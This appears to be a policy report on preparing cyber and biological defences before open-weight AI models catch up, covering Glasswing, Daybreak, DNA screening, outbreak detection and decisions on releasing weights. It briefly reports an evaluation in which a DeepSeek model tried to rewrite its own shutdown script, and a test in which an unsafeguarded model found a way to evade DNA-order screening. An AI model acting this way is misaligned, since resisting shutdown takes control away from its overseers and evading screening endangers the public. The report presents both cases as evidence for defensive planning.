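Engineers can prepare an update early only if they know which flaw it must fix. The developer of a strong closed model can give chosen defenders a head start by letting them use it to search their own software for flaws before attackers have a model as good.

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers must release a fix, and users must install it. Some flaws get stuck at every step, so by the time an open-weight model can find them,

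protected share = share reported × share fixed × share installed.

If half get through each step, seven-eighths of the exposure remains.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. It gave defenders access to the model but did not put it on general sale. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names eleven initial partners, among them the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted other organisations at the launch, which brought the total to about 50.

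On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before receiving the model.

The first partners had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and almost five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's. The June group had it at most eight weeks before Kimi K3's release and three months before GLM-5.3's. Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach Mythos Preview's level within 6 to 12 months of the June announcement, but GLM-5.3 came close to that level on some hacking tests in three months.

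Partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than ten thousand of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

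*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the full effect is at least five times larger, because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders cannot work out what share of these flaws the partners have fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without those repairs appearing in Anthropic's public records.

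Outsiders can follow only the work on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic scans this software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The May figures below come from The Decoder, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
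| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November. The dashboard listed 421 fixes in early September, about a week after GLM-5.3's weights were due out (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). That is roughly how many fixes to open-source software the head start had produced by the time it ended.

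Critics calculate a much lower rate from the same records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get about 0.6%. Cornelißen found that the 217 covers only entries marked "fixed" in a detailed ledger, while 629 includes every fix that maintainers released, even if they never answered the report. Most of the 37,966 findings are possible flaws that no outside firm has checked.

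The 12% is therefore a better measure of how maintainers responded. It may be too low, since 3,225 of the reports went out without outside review and some will be false alarms. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it isn't neutral, but its complaint about the backlog is fair.

### Where the repairs stalled

Human checking was the first bottleneck. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had passed 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, but the company acknowledges that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. In June, VulnCheck estimated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. Between then and November, the models found almost 15,000 more possible flaws, and Anthropic sent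 about 3,500 more reports.

Faster reporting would only have shifted the backlog to maintainers. By May, several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck. Exaggerated ratings also make it harder to decide what to fix first. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

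Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they did not have to report flaws to volunteers and wait. AI can also write fixes, but The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode showing that these fixes can introduce new flaws, so people still need to review them.

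Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A period shorter than the industry's usual 90 days makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws themselves. But if volunteer maintainers can't keep up, Anthropic will publish details of flaws that nobody has fixed. Funding maintainers would do more good than a deadline alone.

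Installation comes last, and the dashboard doesn't measure it. As the earlier patching figures showed, a typical organisation takes weeks to install a fix.

It is also unclear how many attacks the repairs prevented. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that have been attacked. That may be because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because the fixes arrived in time.

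### Daybreak and the federal clearinghouse

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, combines restricted models for approved defenders with a tool called Codex Security, which scans code and helps repair it. Between March and June 2026, the tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases. OpenAI reports that people marked over 70,000 findings as fixed and that software marked more than 500,000. Calculating a repair rate comparable to Glasswing's would also require the total number of findings and their severity.

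A hacking contest provides more direct evidence that an early fix can stop an attack. Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw, found with GPT-5.5, two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, where researchers demonstrate working attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that contestants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries. They may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that several had relied on the same flaw.

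In June OpenAI limited its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to verified defenders, with extra monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. By August the company was warning that defenders had a "narrowing window". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced a newer model and two levels of access. The same day the company began adding its models to security vendors' products, so that customers could benefit without applying for access themselves.

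The White House announced its own scheme, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It is meant to stop organisations from separately searching for and reporting the same flaws. According to the law firm Steptoe, a presidential order tasks the clearinghouse with coordinating scans, confirming flaws, deciding which to repair first and distributing patches. The Treasury hosts it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and open-source providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

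Gold Eagle could address the duplication that has slowed Glasswing, but it started late. By 14 July, 14 weeks had passed since Mythos Preview was announced, about two-thirds of the time between that announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. According to K&L Gates (2026), the government said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The launch accounts contain promises of speed and scale but no count of completed repairs, so they are not evidence that the clearinghouse has made anyone safer.

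### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

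The FBI's 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. ("Super intelligence" is the term a presidential order tells agencies to use for AI.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

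Some of the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source program that automates penetration testing (breaking into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses). ARTEX appeared in July, and criminals were misusing it within weeks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried it after 8 October. A survey of the internet nevertheless found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels by late November, some of which belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Of these panels, 90% first appeared after the takedown, so recalling an attack tool is evidently about as hard as recalling a model's weights.

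The FBI describes mostly familiar methods. Attackers mapped systems connected to the internet, tested stolen logins and tried common passwords on many accounts (password spraying). They also combined several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator access. These methods do not require undiscovered software flaws. Glasswing concentrated on such flaws, so fixing every one it found would still have left many of these routes open.

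The reports don't show how much open-weight models contributed to the rise. The NCSC names two sources of AI, and one of them, resold access, can include access to closed models. ARTEX is a framework that directs a model's work, so finding it on a victim's network does not reveal which model the attacker used. AI companies can't measure the contribution of open-weight models on their own. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes about Anthropic's data, a company sees only misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched.

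The rise that the NCSC reported began just after GLM-5.3's weights were due out, which suggests a link but doesn't prove one. The FBI dates criminal use of ARTEX to August or earlier, and investigators may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

The attacks also do not prove that the preparation failed. Break-ins that patches prevented do not appear in incident reports, so nobody knows how bad the autumn would have been without Glasswing and Daybreak. Investigators could learn more by recording how each attacker got in, which model they used if known, and whether a fix was available. If many attackers used flaws that already had fixes, the main weakness would be that organisations had not installed them. If most used passwords and configuration mistakes, more time to search code for flaws would have helped little.

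### Defences that work without warning

Several defences would have been worthwhile whether the lag was five months or zero. They don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, which directly counters password spraying. A 2023 Microsoft study of business accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by more than 99%, and by 98.6% where the password had already leaked. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this result because it sells such systems, but the measured effect is very large. Many online services include the feature at no extra charge, so adopting it mainly takes staff time. The FBI also recommends replacing machines' permanent passwords with short-lived credentials that each work for only one task.

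**Automatic updates** can cut the time to install a fix from weeks to days, but they can also spread a bad update. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Releasing updates to a small group first reduces that risk but delays the fix somewhat for everyone else. Industrial equipment that cannot restart safely needs other protection.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is allowed to use. Most of the publicly catalogued flaws on Anthropic's dashboard involve such errors. Google began writing new parts of Android in memory-safe languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google did this without rewriting most of the old code, which keeps the cost down, but it took five years.

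**Network separation.** Dividing a network into sections limits how far an intruder can go. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread within hours through the shipping company Maersk, which estimated its losses at up to $300 million. One case does not show how much separation saves on average, and dividing an old network can be expensive. The FBI recommends a cheaper first step, which is to block access to administrators' controls from the open internet. Because AI-assisted attacks move quickly, the FBI also advises organisations to isolate affected systems automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards.

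Backups help an organisation recover from ransomware only if attackers can't reach them and staff have practised restoring from them. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos of nearly 3,000 organisations hit by ransomware, the median recovery cost was $3 million for those whose backups the attackers had compromised and $375,000 for the others. Organisations with safe backups were probably better run in other ways too, which may explain part of the gap. Backups also don't prevent attackers from leaking or selling data they have already stolen.

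**Support for small operators.** A clinic or a town's water company may have nobody to manage its cyber defences. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies five basic protections, including secure settings and prompt updates. In 2024 certification cost the smallest organisations £320 plus tax, though fixing their systems could cost much more. The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to get certified, so the true effect is probably smaller. Even so, paying for certification and hands-on help would let a government protect many small operators at a low price.

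These measures would leave fewer easy ways in for a model much stronger than today's and give staff more time to respond, though none of them would stop every attack by such a model.

### Who misses out when access is selective

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, or at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

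It made sense to start with large software makers. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and one repair by such a company can protect customers outside Glasswing. Anthropic could not have checked hundreds of thousands of applicants in April, and wider access would have made misuse or theft more likely.

But this benefit reaches only people who use the partners' software and install the updates. A hospital may depend on a program that a local contractor wrote years ago, and no partner will search it for flaws. Configuration mistakes also differ between organisations, so each organisation has to find its own or pay someone else to. Countries outside the programme have the same problem with software that only they use.

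Partners' knowledge also spread slowly. They had initially agreed to keep their findings confidential, and Anthropic lifted that restriction in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Early secrecy protects users until a flaw is fixed, but it also means outsiders learn late which kinds of mistake the model finds most easily, mistakes they could look for in their own code.

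By October Anthropic was offering wider access through three levels of approval. The Hacker News reports that, out of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 without approval, 46 at the level meant for defensive work, and none at the level for authorised attack testing. Most everyday defence does not involve such tasks, but an organisation that wants to simulate an attack on its own network must pass the stricter application. Small operators are less likely to have anyone who can apply.

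OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access for frontline defenders. Whether this helps the smallest defenders will depend on how much of the money also pays people to check the findings and install the fixes.

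## Preparing biological defences before open models catch up

Most biological defences take too long to build during a five-month lag between closed and open models. A vaccine takes about a year even with a programme like Operation Warp Speed, and stockpiles and detection networks can take years. Work on these defences therefore has to start before any closed model can help a novice make a pathogen.

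An attacker may also need to succeed only once, because an infectious disease spreads by itself. If each attempt has a chance p of starting an outbreak, and n people try independently, the chance of at least one outbreak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 100 independent attempts at a biological attack each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Halving the chance per attempt lowers that only to about 39%. These inputs are invented, and known attempts have been rare, but prevention needs support from defences that limit an outbreak once it has begun.

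### From intention to outbreak

| Stage | Main defences | What an open-weight model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Law, police work, fear of being identified | Little |
| Planning | Safeguards on AI models | Users can remove them |
| Obtaining materials | Screening of DNA orders, checks on customers | It may help users look for gaps |
| Laboratory work | Lack of skill, controls on laboratories | Better advice lowers the skill needed |
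| First infections | Detection, cleaner indoor air | Little |
| Wider spread | Respirators, treatments, vaccines | Little |

Open release does the most damage at the planning stage of a biological attack, where even closed models give some dangerous help. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests after its limited release and answered 99% of harmless ones.

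The right defence also depends on the attacker. An analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) proposes nine layers of defence, because cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state. Governments have to deter states instead. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution (establishing who was responsible) as one way to do that.

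### How much AI helps novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without coaching on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

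Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). With so few successes, the study couldn't detect a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. AI users tended to get further through the tasks, including those they didn't finish.

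Trials of computer-based tasks have had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

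A common explanation for the gap between these results is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn only by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice also played a part. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reread the Active Site participants' AI conversations and notebooks for one task, which required choosing the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 AI users who had requested the right pieces. Only 12 finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

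Models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection anyway, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat trial found a fivefold improvement. That is an informed guess, but it suggests that they expect other obstacles to offset much of the improvement.

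Closed models have kept improving at the written tests. SecureBio (2026) found in April that GPT-5.5 scored 52% on a set of practical virology questions, higher than every human expert who had taken it.

There are fewer measurements of open-weight models. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy for biological misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this copy scored about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, a closed model released less than four months earlier. The copy also scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model already available. On this evidence, open-weight models lagged closed ones by about as little in biological knowledge as in hacking, at least for an attacker able to match OpenAI's retraining.

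OpenAI reduced the share of biological data in gpt-oss's training, with no visible effect on its biology scores. Stricter filtering may work better. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment that removed such data from the training of small models. The models then scored near chance on questions about biological risks, and stayed well below unfiltered models even after retraining on the missing subject. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. For models that specialise in biological data rather than language, Wei (2025) considers it unclear whether a determined user could get around filtering.

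The Active Site trial used only closed models, but their classifiers were off, which made them close to what a person gets from downloaded weights. Open-weight models have since surpassed the closed models of mid-2025, so the trial probably understates how much a 2026 open-weight model could help.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories that need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a specialist supplier. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and have staff review anything suspicious. Screening works the same way whether the customer took advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

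Nucleic acid screening is cheap compared with other biological defences. Free software exists, so the main burdens are staff time and delays for honest customers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software a few years later, but its use was voluntary, so suppliers that screened had to compete with others that avoided the expense.

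In the United States, screening became compulsory for part of the market on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the new White House policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Suppliers must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and must report suspicious orders. If a grant holder breaks the rules, the government can end its funding and refuse it more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

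The policy does not cover private laboratories and individuals, which is a serious gap because an attacker is unlikely to rely on federal funding. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders and undergo audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject as still in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so NTI wants sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

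The European Commission proposed binding screening rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. The UK published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread screening further than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

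Specialists welcomed the November policy but had reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises coverage in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said some key wording was still vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, and that DNA synthesis is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

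AI could also weaken screening. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to get past the screening tools that suppliers use. On most attempts it found a known method that defeats one commercial program, although SecureBio says the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused. Suppliers should expect a comparable open-weight model within months and fix their software before it is released.

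The funder Sentinel Bio already expects screening requirements to keep changing. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that recent advances mean screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They would move money elsewhere if screening became much less reliable.

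### Detecting an outbreak early

If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak ten days sooner means facing a quarter as many cases. Ordinary tests check for a pathogen that someone already suspects, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal one that nobody was looking for.

Sewage is a convenient source because one sample covers thousands of people, but the pathogen makes up very little of it. If a fraction f of the genetic fragments comes from the pathogen, a laboratory that reads N fragments will find on average

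N × f

of them. Suppose the fraction is one in ten million. Reading a billion fragments would turn up about 100 from the pathogen. At an earlier point, with a hundredth as many people infected, the same work would turn up about one, which is easy to miss. Earlier warning therefore requires much more sequencing. Swabs from patients usually contain more of the pathogen, but each covers only one person, and that person has often been ill for days.

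Parts of such a system exist. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched a national wastewater network in September 2020, which grew to more than 1,000 sites within about two years. The network mainly tests for known pathogens. The CDC also swabs volunteers arriving at airports, and found one Omicron subvariant this way 43 days before anyone else reported it in the country. In London, St Thomas' Hospital sequences samples from patients with severe respiratory infections and can return results within six hours. The British government said in November 2024 that it would extend the scheme to as many as 30 hospital sites.

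Money is the main obstacle to keeping these systems running. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the wastewater network's budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Responsibility is another, because an alarm is useful only if an official has the authority to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

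### Respirators and cleaner air

A good respirator filters out any airborne pathogen, including ones nobody has identified. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Most of those masks were disposable. Elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubber face piece and replaceable filters, would make a stockpile last much longer.

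The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, counted about 55 million workers in essential industries in 2020. Buying each of them an elastomeric respirator would cost $2.2 billion, assuming a price of $40 each. Someone would also have to store the respirators near the workers, replace perished parts and teach people to fit them. A central warehouse would be easier to run, but getting the respirators to workers in an emergency would take longer.

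Cleaner indoor air protects people before anyone knows an outbreak has begun. Building managers can increase ventilation, add filters or install ultraviolet lamps that inactivate airborne germs. The number of infections this prevents is less clear. In an Australian trial of ultraviolet lamps in care homes, published in 2025, respiratory infections fell by about 9% on the main measure, which could be due to chance, and by about 12% on a secondary one. A reduction of that size would be worthwhile every winter but would not stop a pandemic.

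The American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but it is not binding unless a government or building owner adopts it. Owners have a weak incentive to adopt it because they pay for the equipment while the occupants get most of the benefit.

### Treatments and fast vaccines

Most antiviral drugs work against one virus or a few close relatives. A broad-spectrum drug targets something that many viruses share, so doctors could try it while researchers are still studying a new disease. No existing drug works against every important family of viruses. Companies have little reason to finish developing a broad-spectrum drug for a disease that may never appear, so progress depends on public money. In March 2025 the US National Institutes of Health ended funding for a group of research centres set up to find antivirals against potential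 pandemic viruses.

Vaccine platforms save time by reusing most of a tested production process. To make a new mRNA vaccine, for example, a manufacturer changes the genetic instructions and keeps nearly everything else the same. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund, wants a vaccine to be ready for first use within 100 days after a new pandemic threat is identified. Developers can hope to meet that target only if they have already tested prototype vaccines for related viruses and factories are ready. Vaccinating whole populations would take longer.

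The United States has moved in the other direction on mRNA. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 projects worth almost $500 million. The Biden administration's 2021 pandemic plan, which gives an idea of what a serious programme costs, called for $24.2 billion for vaccines and $11.8 billion for treatments over seven to ten years.

### Ranking defences when no trigger will fire

Without an evaluation trigger to show which danger is closest, planners can still ask whether a defence would justify its cost against natural outbreaks alone, how long it would take to build, and whether it would work regardless of which AI model an attacker used. The first question deserves the most weight, because natural pandemics will certainly come, whereas nobody knows when or whether an AI-assisted attack will.

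Let q be the yearly chance of a severe natural pandemic and D the damage it would do. A defence that costs C a year pays for itself if the share of the damage it prevents is greater than

C / (q × D).

Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 is about 2% a year. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put Covid-19's cost to the United States at about $16 trillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $320 billion a year.

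The table applies this test to four defences. It spreads the cost of the respirators over an assumed ten-year life and the 2021 plan's budgets over seven years. The lead times for respirators and treatments are rough estimates.

| Rank | Defence | Cost per year | Share of damage it must prevent | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respirators for essential workers | $0.22 billion | 0.07% | 1 to 2 years |
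| 2 | Wastewater network | $0.125 billion | 0.04% | About 2 years |
| 3 | Faster vaccines | $3.5 billion | 1.1% | 7 to 10 years |
| 4 | Broad-spectrum treatments | $1.7 billion | 0.5% | 7 to 10 years or more |

All four defences work whichever model an attacker used, and each needs to prevent only a small share of the damage from pandemics to justify its cost. Even if severe pandemics were four times rarer, vaccines would need to prevent only about 4% of the damage. The ranking is therefore partly a judgement about lead time and reliability. Respirators rank above the cheaper wastewater network because they protect people directly, while the value of a detection network depends on how people respond to what it finds. The present network would also need more sequencing to find an unknown pathogen. Vaccines rank above treatments because vaccine technology has already worked in a pandemic.

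A government that can afford all four should start the vaccine work immediately, because it takes a long time, and buy the respirators in the meantime. The table omits cleaner air because its cost varies too much between buildings.

DNA screening would come last on this test because it does nothing against natural outbreaks. Planners should still keep it, and judge it separately by how much it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack. Screening costs governments little and can stop an attack before anyone falls ill, and the American policy needs only 11 months to take full effect.

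### Whether governments will pay

Governments may not fund these defences, because they rarely pay to prepare for disasters that haven't happened. In a 2009 study of American disaster spending and elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Pandemic policy since Covid-19 fits that pattern. Congress never fully funded the 2021 plan, and the cuts to vaccine and antiviral research came within five years of the first Covid-19 vaccines.

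Some defences depend more on regulation than on funding, which is partly why nucleic acid synthesis screening has advanced. Hopkins credits support from both parties and from suppliers, who want their competitors to face the same obligations. Researchers and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But Congress had not passed a law by early December, and NIST's part in the new policy depends on available funding.

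Fear of AI may also be changing the politics of biosecurity. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity work after deep cuts to the departments responsible. Such attention can fade quickly, so planners should use it first to secure defences that keep working after their funding ends, such as respirators stored in hospitals, before those that need continuous funding, such as sequencing laboratories.

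## How a developer decides whether to release weights

Until governments pay for these defences, much depends on whether the developer of a dangerous model publishes its weights. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so the checks have to happen before release.

### From test to decision

A developer first tests the model in the form a capable misuser would have it. Downloaded weights come without a hosted service's filters, so testers switch those off. They also train away the model's refusals, give it tools such as a web browser and work hard to elicit dangerous skills. Filters can hide a lot of dangerous behavior. In an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned and Concordia AI published in November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching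 Open-Source AI* (2026).

The effort testers should make depends on whom they are imitating. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they specify six things about the misuser before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A student with a gaming computer and a free weekend can do far less with a model than a funded team with a year. A developer who has already specified the misuser can't respond to a bad result by assuming a less capable one. Medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial for a similar reason.

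Next, the developer compares the result with a threshold. An absolute threshold concerns whether the model would give the chosen misuser enough help to cause a stated harm. Many developers also consider marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the weights are published − risk if they are not.

The second term covers everything the misuser could use instead, so a dangerous model may add almost no marginal risk if a similar one can already be downloaded. The marginal risk depends on the baseline, which might be a textbook, a filtered closed model or another company's open weights, and people often disagree about which to use.

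Test results may also be unclear. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that it might soon be impossible to rule out that a model has crossed the next threshold. Because an open release is permanent, a developer considering one should treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold.

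The developer then has four main options.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone who can run the weights | Nothing in copies people have already downloaded |
| Delay | Nobody outside, until a set date or condition | Everything, until release |
| Access for vetted users | Approved people or organisations | Hosted access, but not weights already sent out |
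| Hosted service only | Any customer, through filters | The filters, the accounts and the model itself |

A staged release widens access to a model in steps, for example from a hosted service to vetted testers and then to everyone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that stages let a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. It released the largest in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had published their own replica of that version in August, so people could already get a similar model during the last months that OpenAI withheld its own.

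The stages in 2026 were much shorter, at about two weeks each for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two weeks is long enough to run existing hacking tests, but not a laboratory trial with novices. Announcing a publication date in advance also pressures a developer to go ahead after a worrying result. It would be safer to announce a condition for moving to the next stage instead, such as a completed outside test.

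Vetted users may not need the weights, so a developer with serious concerns would do better to give them a hosted version with fewer restrictions. Weights can leak even when a company shares them only with approved researchers, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

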